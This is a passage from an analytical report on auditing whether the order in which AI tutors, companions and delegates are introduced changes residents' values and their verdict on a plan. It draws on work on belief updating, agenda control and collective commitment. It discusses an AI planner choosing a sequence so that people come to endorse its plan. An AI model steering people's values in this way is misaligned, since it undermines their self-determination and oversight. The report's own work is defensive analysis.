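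Schwitzgebel's best reply is that nobody has to reject every way of learning that shows an order effect, because the decision depends on how large and how common the effects are. He also doubts that experts learned anything from a brief experiment that would justify changing their minds about the stories. He points out that the 2012 study asked about the doctrine of double effect after participants had read all the stories, which makes its result a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. That result is uncertain, though, because the 2015 figures for the doctrine barely differed between orders and came from too few philosophers to be conclusive.

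His point about size helps an auditor. Ordinary instability may explain a three-point difference in endorsement between orders, but in the worked audit endorsement was 69% after CGT and 23% after CTG, which needs a better explanation. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, recalls that a few decades ago many people thought human judgement was radically unstable and easily influenced by barely noticeable factors, and says that things have changed a great deal since then. An auditor shouldn't assume that swings this large are normal.

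Residents' votes at each step may differ between orders only because of updating effects, since people who vote on delegates after five years with companions know things that people who vote on delegates first do not. A difference in endorsement of the endpoint is closer to a genuine ordering effect, because everyone has by then lived with all three changes. But residents can also learn from the sequence itself. If the government gives AI a vote before it lets AI teach a child to read, they may learn something about the government's priorities and reasonably hold it against the finished plan.

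### Who is affected by order

Experiments on belief are easier to interpret than experiments on moral judgement, because questions of belief often have a right answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises work by Hogarth and Einhorn, who found that people can give too much weight to early or late evidence, depending on the sequence.

Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, looked at how many people this affects. Participants saw four cards drawn one at a time from one of two decks, with each card going back into the deck afterwards. In one version, deck A had six blue cards and four orange ones, and deck B had the reverse. After each card, participants estimated the probability that the cards were coming from deck A. If they saw three blue cards and one orange card, the correct answer was

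0.6³ × 0.4 / (0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.4³ × 0.6) ≈ 0.69,

wherever the orange card came in the sequence.

Of 47 participants, 33 showed no order effect. The other 14 gave estimates that were 38 percentage points lower on average when the orange card came last, and they often favoured the wrong deck. With decks that were 80% one colour, 11 of 48 participants reacted this way. The error was temporary. After two blue cards and then an orange one, the average estimate was about 9 points lower than when the same three cards came in another order. One more blue card reduced the difference to about 1 point.

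This is a reason for an auditor to look beyond averages. A 10-point difference in average endorsement between two orders could come from a small shift in every resident or a large shift in a minority. It is also a reason to wait before surveying people if the final change went badly, because some may be overreacting to it.

Sarnoff also tested what economists call prior sufficiency, which means that people with the same current belief react the same way to the next piece of evidence, however they came to that belief. Participants updated from a probability they had reached themselves during the card sequence and, in a separate task, from about the same probability given to them by the experimenter. When the fourth card was blue, their estimates were 6.9 points higher in the sequence than in the separate task, and 13.6 points higher with the 80% decks. Even participants who showed no order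 effect failed this test.

The worked audit assumes prior sufficiency, meaning that each change acts only on the current value of v. Two populations with a v of 0.50 would therefore react identically to tutors, whatever their history. If this assumption fails for cards, it could easily fail for values. A simulated resident that an auditor starts from a summary such as "trust in AI: 0.5" may then react differently from one that has lived through the earlier changes.

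An auditor can't learn from the cards how much order ought to matter in the region. The draws were independent and Bayes' rule gave the right answer, but no comparable rule determines what residents should value after ten years with a companion. Even for beliefs, some theories are less strict than Bayes' rule. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* requires order to be irrelevant only when the pieces of information neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Residents' experiences of companions and delegates probably do one or the other. By that standard, an auditor could expect order not to matter for repainting the buses and renaming a park, but couldn't expect the same for companions and delegates.

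### When the same change is a different experience

Residents who go through changes in different orders may not really be going through the same changes. Philosophers have discussed a precise version of this problem involving Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating beliefs.

Ordinary conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule, applies when someone becomes certain of something. If they learn two facts, they end up with the same beliefs in either order. Jeffrey conditionalization covers experiences that leave people uncertain. If an experience sets someone's credence (degree of belief) in E to q, their new credence in another claim H is

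P_new(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q).

Let E be the claim that AI systems put residents' interests first, and H the claim that AI delegates would vote well. Suppose a resident thinks H is 80% likely if E is true and 20% likely if it is false. One experience sets their credence in E to 0.7, and another sets it to 0.4:

| Credence in E | Final credence in H |
|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 |
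| 0.4, then 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 |

The rule doesn't commute, meaning the order of the inputs affects the result. Here the later experience completely overrides the earlier one, so the resident ends up doubtful about delegates in one order and hopeful in the other.

*Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (Lange 2000) defends the rule by arguing that reversing the order of the numbers does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them. Suppose the resident starts with a credence of 0.5. An experience that lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4 must be quite discouraging, while one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 is only slightly discouraging. The second row of the table therefore describes different experiences from the first.

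Odds make this easier to see. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the odds by 7/3, and going from 0.7 to 0.4 multiplies them by 2/7. If the same multipliers come in the opposite order, the resident falls from 0.5 to about 0.22 and then rises to 0.4, the same endpoint as before. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed describing experiences by multipliers roughly like these, so that their order would not matter.

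Daniel Garber objected that repeating an experience would then have absurd effects. If a pleasant chat with a companion multiplied the odds by 7/3, ten identical chats would raise the resident's probability from 0.5 to more than 0.999, even though the tenth chat taught them almost nothing new. The effect of an experience seems to depend on what came before it.

Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that Lange's defence doesn't save Jeffrey's rule in general. If Lange is right, the rule takes a different kind of input from ordinary conditionalization, which Cassell thinks is itself a defect. On this view, the rule is defective either because its inputs don't commute or because the inputs that do commute are the wrong kind.

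An auditor has to decide when two changes count as the same. If they count as the same only when people experience them in the same way, a planner can dismiss any bad result by saying that reordering produced different changes, so no plan could fail. It is better for an audit to count changes as the same when the institution and its rules are the same. Some plans will then fail because people's experiences differed, even without steering, so this definition is better only if the auditor reports those differences as a possible explanation.

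#### Finding out that the light was red

Jonathan Weisberg's 2009 paper *Commutativity or Holism?* raised another difficulty for both rules. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a sock is red. They look at it, it appears red, and their credence rises to 90%. Then they learn that the room has a red light bulb. Their credence should fall back to about 30%, because any pale sock would look red under that light.

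Jeffrey's rule, applied in the obvious way, leaves them at 90%. Before they looked, they saw no connection between the colour of the sock and the colour of the bulb. Under the rule, looking changes how likely they think the sock is to be red but doesn't create a connection, so news about the bulb doesn't change their view of the sock.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. Gallow accepts the argument and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on a person's other theories. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of possibilities, and that the rule works with the right set. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also thinks there is no real problem.

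An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute. Someone who knew about the bulb before looking would have stayed at about 30%, and someone who finds out afterwards should return to that figure. In this case, the order affects what a person believes along the way, but a reasonable person ends with the same belief in either order.

The same should be true of some disagreements in the region. Suppose it emerges in year 12 that the companions' makers had trained them to praise AI delegates. Residents who had spent years confiding in companions should now discount that praise as much as residents who knew about the training from the start. To test this, the auditor can give people shaped by CTG and people shaped by GTC the same full account of how each institution works and what went wrong with it. If their verdicts converge, they had probably been missing different facts. If people shaped by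 CTG remain much keener on delegates, their values may differ, or they may still trust what they heard from a source they now know to be biased.

### Orders that prepare people

Medical students learn anatomy before they operate on anyone. If a school reversed the order, its graduates would probably think worse of surgery, but nobody would accuse a school of manipulating students by teaching anatomy first. Some of the region's orders could be worse for the same reason. For example, residents might get more out of having a delegate if they had first learned from a tutor how delegates reach their decisions.

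L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why people can't simply assess such benefits in advance. One of her examples, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is the durian, a fruit that some people love and others despise. Hearing that it smells like dead rats doesn't tell someone what it tastes like or whether they will like it. Eating one changes what they know, which Paul calls epistemic transformation. Other experiences also change a person's core preferences, which she calls personal transformation. Falling in love does both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

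Agnes Callard's work suggests that people can still have good reasons to seek such a change. Her *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) distinguishes self-cultivation from aspiration. An aspirant acquires new values, whereas a self-cultivator acquires skills or habits that serve the values they already have, for example by learning public speaking to get a promotion.

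Someone who takes a course in classical music can't yet fully appreciate what they hope to gain from it. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* describes such a person as someone who knows their appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. Their reason for taking the course can't be worked out from their current desires alone. If she is right, an auditor who judged an endpoint only by residents' starting values would wrongly reject some results of education.

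This gives a planner a convenient defence, since it can describe almost any order as educational. The auditor should therefore ask whether residents wanted the preparation, as Callard's music student did, and whether they knew what it was for.

Results can also help to distinguish education from softening people up. A good music course teaches students to recognise a bad performance as well as to enjoy a good one. The auditor could therefore show residents two schemes for AI delegates, one sound and one with a serious flaw, such as a rule that lets delegates change their own instructions. Here are some invented approval rates:

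| Residents | Sound scheme | Flawed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Without tutors | 45% | 40% |
| With tutors, if tutors educate | 70% | 15% |
| With tutors, if tutors only make people warmer towards AI | 70% | 65% |

If tutors help people to judge delegates, approval of the flawed scheme should fall. If it rises almost as much as approval of the sound scheme, residents have become more favourable but no better at telling a sound scheme from a flawed one. An auditor who asked only about the sound scheme couldn't distinguish these cases, because approval would rise from 45% to 70% in both.

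The auditor can also add the missing preparation to the other order. If residents who get delegates first took a six-month course about them and then reached the same verdict as residents who had tutors first, the planner would have a good explanation for the disagreement. It would also have less reason to insist on its own order, because a short course would prepare residents just as well.

### Two places to settle

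Residents' values may keep shifting after the last change. The earlier calculation, in which the gap between two populations halved every five years, assumed that both were moving toward the same end point. Von Weizsäcker also considers a case with two end points.

He draws a consumer's budget as a straight line with two stable points, A and B. Consumers whose preferences start on one side of a watershed between the points end up at A, and those who start on the other side end up at B. He ranks B above A, but someone at A prefers A to anything nearby that they can afford, so they stay there.

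There is a series of steps from A to B that the consumer would approve, but the early steps cost more than the budget allows. The consumer could borrow money, follow the steps to a point just below B, and repay the loan with the money they no longer spend. Von Weizsäcker thinks most people would not know this was possible and would behave as if A were the best they could do.

He sees something similar in politics. Britain, Germany and Switzerland pay for health care in different ways, and he says each country strongly prefers its own system. He suspects the systems aren't equally good, so two of the three countries could improve. If the three publics judged each other's systems, each might well approve only of its own. In the cross-judgement table, that pattern would suggest that people had adapted to their own order, even though no planner had chosen these histories to produce it.

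A watershed could turn a small effect of order into a large one. In the worked audit, v ends at 0.38 after CTG and 0.33 after CGT. Suppose v then rises slowly to 0.60 if it is above 0.35 and falls slowly to 0.10 if it is below. The gap between the two populations would grow from 0.05 to 0.50. A planner that put delegates before tutors just to save money would have the same effect as one that did so to change people's values. An auditor who surveyed residents straight after the last change would badly underestimate the eventual disagreement.

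#### Von Weizsäcker's test for advertising

Von Weizsäcker uses the same figure to argue that advertising is illegitimate if it keeps people at a worse stable point, such as A, when they would otherwise have settled at the better one. He sees no reason to favour the preferences people had before they saw the advertising if preferences adapt to whatever people consume. Economists used to assume that those earlier preferences were the true ones, so they treated persuasive advertising as a waste.

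Cigarettes are his main example. Smokers at A might be better off at B but lack the willpower to get there without help. He considers advertising illegitimate if it is the reason they are at A.

This test is hard to apply to the region's plan. It would ask whether the planner's order leaves people at a worse stable point than they would otherwise have reached, but the region's changes have to come in some order, whereas a company can decide not to advertise. In the worked audit, three of the six orders leave v above the watershed and three leave it below, so there is no neutral order to compare with. An auditor could instead use the order that the planner would have chosen on practical grounds alone. In the example where CGT had a practical score of 58, that order was CTG, and choosing CGT instead would make v eventually settle at 0.10 rather than 0.60.

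The auditor must also say which of these is worse, and von Weizsäcker's ranking is not much help. It compares the situations people live in by whether a series of approved steps leads from one to the other. In an order audit, both populations have the same tutors, companions and delegates but differ in what they value, which his ranking doesn't compare.

The ranking might apply if the two populations went on to live differently, for instance if one left every vote to its delegates and the other voted in person on anything important. The auditor could then offer each population small, reversible steps towards the other's way of life. If most people in the first population chose to vote on more and more questions themselves, while few in the second moved the opposite way, that would be some evidence for voting in person. If both populations stayed where they were, the auditor would have no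 ranking and should report that.

Even with a ranking, a planner can pass the test while secretly moving people from a worse stable point to a better one. This would still be wrong by Ammann's criterion of self-determination.

### Weaker standards

Orders can disagree for innocent reasons, so an auditor may want to require less than full agreement. One option is to compare only the orders that residents would themselves have reason to choose. Suppose residents want tutors to come before delegates, so that they can learn how delegates work before any delegate votes for them. That leaves TCG, TGC and CTG, and rules out the planner's own order, CGT. In the worked audit, residents reject the endpoint after all three remaining orders, so these orders agree on a verdict against the plan.

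A different reason could lead to a different result. If residents want to try AI in private life before they give it public power, companions must come before delegates, which leaves the orders TCG, CTG and CGT. Residents reject the endpoint after two of these and endorse it after the third. The auditor should therefore collect residents' reasons before estimating any verdicts. The auditor should not accept "people will like the result more" as a reason, because a planner that is steering people could always offer it.

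Another option is to require agreement only on core commitments. People shaped by different orders may disagree about whether they like living with delegates but agree that residents must be able to vote them out, that nobody should have to use a companion, and that a child may have a human teacher. An auditor can check whether support for these commitments holds under every order and whether the endpoint satisfies them. This standard allows much reasonable disagreement about how to live.

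The commitments have to be specific, though. Almost everyone will agree that people should be free, even if their idea of freedom has changed completely. A better question is whether an 80-year-old should be able to dismiss her delegate on a day's notice without losing any other service. The auditor should also check whether support has fallen in every order, since people can agree about a commitment because they have all stopped caring about it.

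The least demanding standard is disclosure. It allows any amount of disagreement between orders, provided the planner reports it before the first vote. For the worked plan, the planner would have to state that it expects 69% of residents to endorse the endpoint after CGT and 23% after CTG. It would fail if it reported 69% and 65% instead. A planner that passes has been honest about the effect of the order, but residents may still be unable to imagine what either future would be like, and children born after the vote will never have had the choice.

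Strict invariance, which requires the same verdict after every permissible order, still has much in its favour. Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* discusses the principle that the order in which someone acquires evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable for them to believe. She uses it to criticise the common view that someone who disagrees with an equally well-informed person should move towards that person's opinion.

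Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 and always moves halfway toward the credence of each person they meet. If they meet a person at 0.4 and then one at 0.2, they end at 0.40. In the opposite order, they end at 0.45. The method gives half of the weight to whoever speaks last, for no good reason. Averaging all three opinions at once gives 0.47 in any order. In this case, the failure of invariance reveals a real fault that would be hard to notice from either sequence alone.

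Strict invariance also gives a planner fewer decisions to influence. Each weaker standard requires someone to decide which reasons are good, which commitments are central or how much disclosure is enough, and a persuasive planner could influence that decision. Comparing every permissible order requires none of these decisions, although the auditor still has to choose the constraints and whose values count.

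The auditor should therefore probably measure agreement across all permissible orders and publish the result, even if the region uses a weaker standard to decide whether the plan is acceptable. The region should choose that standard before it sees the result. Otherwise, the planner could see how the orders disagree and then argue for a standard its plan meets.

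## What to do with a plan whose orders disagree

After an audit shows that the verdict depends on the order, someone still has to decide what to do with the plan. In the worked audit, residents would consent to every step under TCG, CTG and CGT, but they endorse the endpoint only after CGT, the order the planner recommends. The region could change who chooses the order, ask for a different plan, limit how far the plan can go, or reject it.

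### Taking the order away from the planner

The simplest way to do this is to draw the order by lot. According to *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), a blog post about Peter Stone's book of the same name, Stone thinks the distinguishing feature of lotteries is their "sanitizing effect". A draw keeps all reasons out of a decision, so the planner could no longer pick CGT for its effect on residents' values.

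A random draw ignores good reasons for choosing an order as well as bad ones. Residents would refuse three of the six orders partway through. If the region drew only from the other three, the expected share of residents who endorse the endpoint would be about 36%, down from 69% under CGT, because CTG would win only 23% and TCG 16%. Whether that is a loss is debatable, since CGT gets its extra support by lowering v further. But a medical school that drew lots to decide whether to teach anatomy or surgery first would clearly be making a mistake. The region should therefore remove harmful orders before the draw, which gives some of the planner's power to whoever decides what counts as harmful.

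An elected council could set the order instead, but it might have its own favourite outcome. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) shows that when people vote sincerely, a computer can quickly find an agenda that makes a given option win, if such an agenda exists. A council with good forecasts of the votes could do this as easily as the planner.

The council would have even more power if it could choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies and three voters who look ahead:

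| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Z is in force, and the person who makes the proposals wants W. All three voters prefer Z to W, yet she gets W in three rounds by proposing Y, then X, then W. The voters can foresee this, but if they reject Y in the first round, she will still have time to get X, which two of the three like less than W.

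The proposer can get her favourite policy, given enough rounds, if for every other policy there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition holds whenever she can add payments to her proposals, and then three rounds are enough under majority rule. In the example, she could get only X if she had to announce all her proposals in advance and stick to them. Whoever sets the region's order should therefore publish it before the first vote and shouldn't be able to add payments later.

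Residents could also choose the order themselves, but the result may depend on how they compare the options. Suppose a third of them rank the orders CTG, TCG, CGT, another third rank them TCG, CGT, CTG, and the rest rank them CGT, CTG, TCG. Majorities then prefer CTG to TCG, TCG to CGT, and CGT to CTG. If residents vote on two orders and then compare the winner with the third, the order left out of the first vote always wins. Asking everyone to rank all three on one ballot would reveal this cycle of preferences, and the region could then draw lots.

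A rule for choosing the order may not last, because a majority that dislikes the resulting order may try to change the rule. Riker (1982), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, calls institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants".

### Looking for a plan that works in any order

The region could ask the planner for a plan that residents would endorse afterward, whichever permissible order the changes came in. Nobody could then gain much influence over the final verdict by controlling the order.

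Switching to a plan that passes the audit means losing whatever the original plan would have done better. Suppose the original would save the region 100 million euros a year, and the best plan that passes would save 70 million. The region would be paying 30 million euros a year, or 150 euros for each of its 200,000 residents, for agreement between the orders. The planner should have to state this figure, and someone else should check it, because a planner that prefers its first plan has a reason to exaggerate the loss.

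Asking for agreement can also backfire, because the planner can make the orders agree by changing people more. If the tutors in the worked audit lowered v by 0.25 instead of 0.10, residents would endorse the endpoint after all six orders, with a final v between 0.15 and 0.33. The region should therefore require that the new plan also move residents' values no further than the old one.

### Voting on the whole path

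Before the first change, the region could hold a vote on the complete sequence and give voters a forecast of how residents' values would shift. This would stop a planner from getting approval one step at a time for a plan people would refuse as a whole. In the worked audit, almost nobody starts with a v low enough to endorse the endpoint, so the plan would probably lose.

The vote is limited by how well people can imagine having different values. Von Weizsäcker thinks people are bad at predicting their own preferences and mostly assume their preferences will stay the same. A resident may read that she will care less about deciding things for herself and not believe it.

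People who consider the whole path may also refuse a first step they like if they dislike what would follow. Von Weizsäcker calls this "implicit paternalism" and considers it contrary to the spirit of a free society. His objection is reasonable if citizens would freely make the later changes themselves. It is much weaker if a planner has already scheduled those changes, because residents are then just judging the plan they have been given.

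The region could hold an advisory vote on the whole path and a binding vote on each step. If residents reject the path but would accept every step, they will at least know this before the first change affects their judgement.

### Promising to stop

Residents who want companions but fear delegates might agree to the companions if the region promised to stop there. Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016), in *Collective Commitment*, studied when such promises can win a majority. In their main example, a moderate reform may open the way to a radical one. Three equally large groups value the outcomes as follows:

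| Group | No reform | Moderate reform | Radical reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the radical reform will turn out to be feasible once the moderate one is in place. If it is, B and C will vote for it. Groups A and C would therefore each lose 0.5 on average if the moderate reform passed, so they block it.

A promise to stop at the moderate reform doesn't settle the disagreement, even though A and B both prefer that to no reform. C can offer B a promise to go on to the radical reform if it is feasible. Both prefer this, because B then expects 2.5 instead of 2, and C expects −0.5 instead of −2. But A can then point out to C that they would both be better off with no reform, and the same cycle of offers can begin again.

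Roessler and colleagues proved that this happens whenever simple majorities make every decision, including the choice of promise. Either no promise beats what would happen without one, or any promise that does is part of a circle like this. To prove it, they take a promise, find the last point where it departs from what a majority would choose at the time, and change it there to match. Then they do the same for earlier points. A majority prefers each version to the one before, and the final version is what would have happened without a promise. If a majority also prefers the original promise to that outcome, these preferences form a circle.

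The result extends to other voting rules under a condition called power consistency. This condition requires that if two promises differ only in one later decision, any group that could win that decision when it comes up can also win the choice between the promises. If the condition fails, a promise can sometimes beat every alternative.

A plan that changes people's values may well break the condition, because residents who vote today don't yet have the values they will have when delegates are proposed. Today's majority may be able to agree on a promise that a later majority may want to break. Suppose each resident of the region accepts delegates if their v is at most 0.58. With the spread of values used in the worked audit, about 12% would accept delegates at the start and about 60% after living with companions. That 60% could repeal a promise protected only by a simple majority, but not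 one that needs two thirds to repeal. If tutors arrived as well, roughly 90% would accept delegates, which is enough to repeal even the stronger promise.

A promise that nobody could repeal would solve this, but it would let the people of year 0 overrule those of year 15, some of whom hadn't been born when the region made the promise. Roessler and colleagues think such promises are hard to defend ethically when they turn out disastrously for the people who lost their say.

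They also suggest avoiding some of the circles by ruling out promises that treat similar people differently. In one example, a trade reform will benefit one of three groups, but nobody knows which until it starts. With illustrative numbers, the winners gain 9 if the reform lasts two periods and the other groups lose 4 each, so every group expects to gain a little. A promise to keep the reform would still lose to a promise to keep it unless group 1 wins, because groups 2 and 3 prefer the conditional promise. If the region bans promises that single out a group, the promise to keep the reform beats the remaining options. The ban wouldn't help in the example of moderate and radical reform, since none of those promises singles anyone out.

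### Reviews and ways back

If the region can undo each change, a bad order does less damage. For instance, the region could keep some human-taught schools open and hold a review before each new change.

The option to reverse a plan is less useful once people no longer want to reverse it. Suppose 60% of residents would vote to remove the companions after one year, and this share falls by a tenth of its value each year. By year 3 it would be just under 49%, so the companions would stay. The region should probably hold both an early and a late review, since an early one might catch a shift in values that would have faded anyway and a late one might come after people have adapted. The later review should probably also show residents what they said before the plan began.

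Small steps can also make a plan harder to undo. In *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland modelled reforms like those in Eastern Europe and found that gradual packages may be easier to start but harder to reverse, because people invest in response to them. They concluded that the best sequence creates groups who will support further reforms. They present this as good policy, and it meets this report's definition of steering through sequence.

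The region shouldn't announce a final review after which everything is fixed. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, the proposer gets W because everyone knows which round is the last. Ali and colleagues compare this with a version in which she can always make another proposal after a success. Voters who have reached Y then refuse X, because they know she would go straight on to W and a majority prefers Y to W, so she has to settle for Y. These voters have fixed preferences, but residents' values can change, so open-ended reviews would also give a planner more chances to wait until those values suited its next proposal.

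### List's ways out

Some of the disagreement between orders may arise because residents vote on linked questions one at a time, even though their values stay the same. List proves that no voting rule that meets certain conditions can always prevent this, and he describes three ways for a group to avoid it, each of which gives up one of those conditions.

The region could require more than a simple majority for each decision. If it required unanimity, the order would make no difference, but any one resident could block any change. Requiring a large enough majority also prevents contradictory outcomes, and the share needed depends on the number of separate questions. With five questions (the tutors, companions, delegates and common file, plus whether the first three need the file), each decision would need more than 80% support. Any fifth of the residents could then block a change, and one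 order might still settle a question that another left open.

List's second way out is dictatorship, because one person with consistent views gives the same answers in any order. So would an AI planner that decided everything itself. Few residents would accept this as a remedy for a planner with too much influence. It would also fail if living through the changes altered the dictator's views.

The last solution is the left-to-right line-up described earlier, which in the region might run from most to least keen on AI. With an odd number of residents, majority voting then matches the views of the person in the middle, whatever the order. Public debate might lead people to agree in this way on what the dispute is about. Forcing them to agree by limiting the views they may express would be worse than leaving the orders in disagreement.

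None of these methods helps if the changes alter what residents want. For linked questions, a vote on complete packages is probably the better remedy.

### Refusing is also a choice

A region that rejected every plan whose orders disagree would reject most plans, since few combinations of changes have exactly the same effect in every order. Von Weizsäcker's warning about stagnation raises a more general concern. He sorts projects by whether people would approve of them beforehand and whether they would afterwards. When preferences are adaptive, people don't regret what they approved, apart from honest mistakes, but majorities never carry out projects that people would refuse at first and be glad of later.

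He adds that anyone who proposes a change has to justify it, while hardly anyone has to justify leaving things alone. Lawsuits, feasibility studies and negotiations with minorities cause further delay.

This is a good argument against automatic refusal, but it doesn't show that any particular plan deserves approval. As von Weizsäcker acknowledges, nobody can find out exactly what people would have thought of a project that never happened. And if residents adapt to almost anything, they would later be glad of some bad projects too. He prefers markets to majorities, which suggests letting individuals try things where possible. That would work for companions but not for delegates.

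Residents' values may change even if the region refuses the plan, because companies may sell companions and tutors anyway, in whatever order is most profitable. The region should therefore also check how much the effects of refusing depend on that order.

### Matching the response to the finding

A region could use the following table as a starting point:

| What the audit finds | What the region could do | Main drawback |
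|---|---|---|
| The estimates can't separate the orders | Run pilots and take only reversible steps | Delay |
| Orders disagree because the votes are linked | Vote on complete packages | Majorities may still go in a circle |
| Some orders leave people unprepared | Add the preparation to every order, then repeat the audit | Extra time and cost |
| Values differ between orders, but no order is harmful | Draw the order by lot | Ignores good reasons for a particular order |
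| The planner chose its order to change people's values | Reject that order and have another body set a new one | The new body may steer too |
| Residents would accept each step but reject the whole path | Publish the forecast and require two thirds to go past an agreed stopping point | Binds people whose values have changed |
| A step can't be undone and only some orders support it | Leave that step out or postpone it | Loses its benefits |
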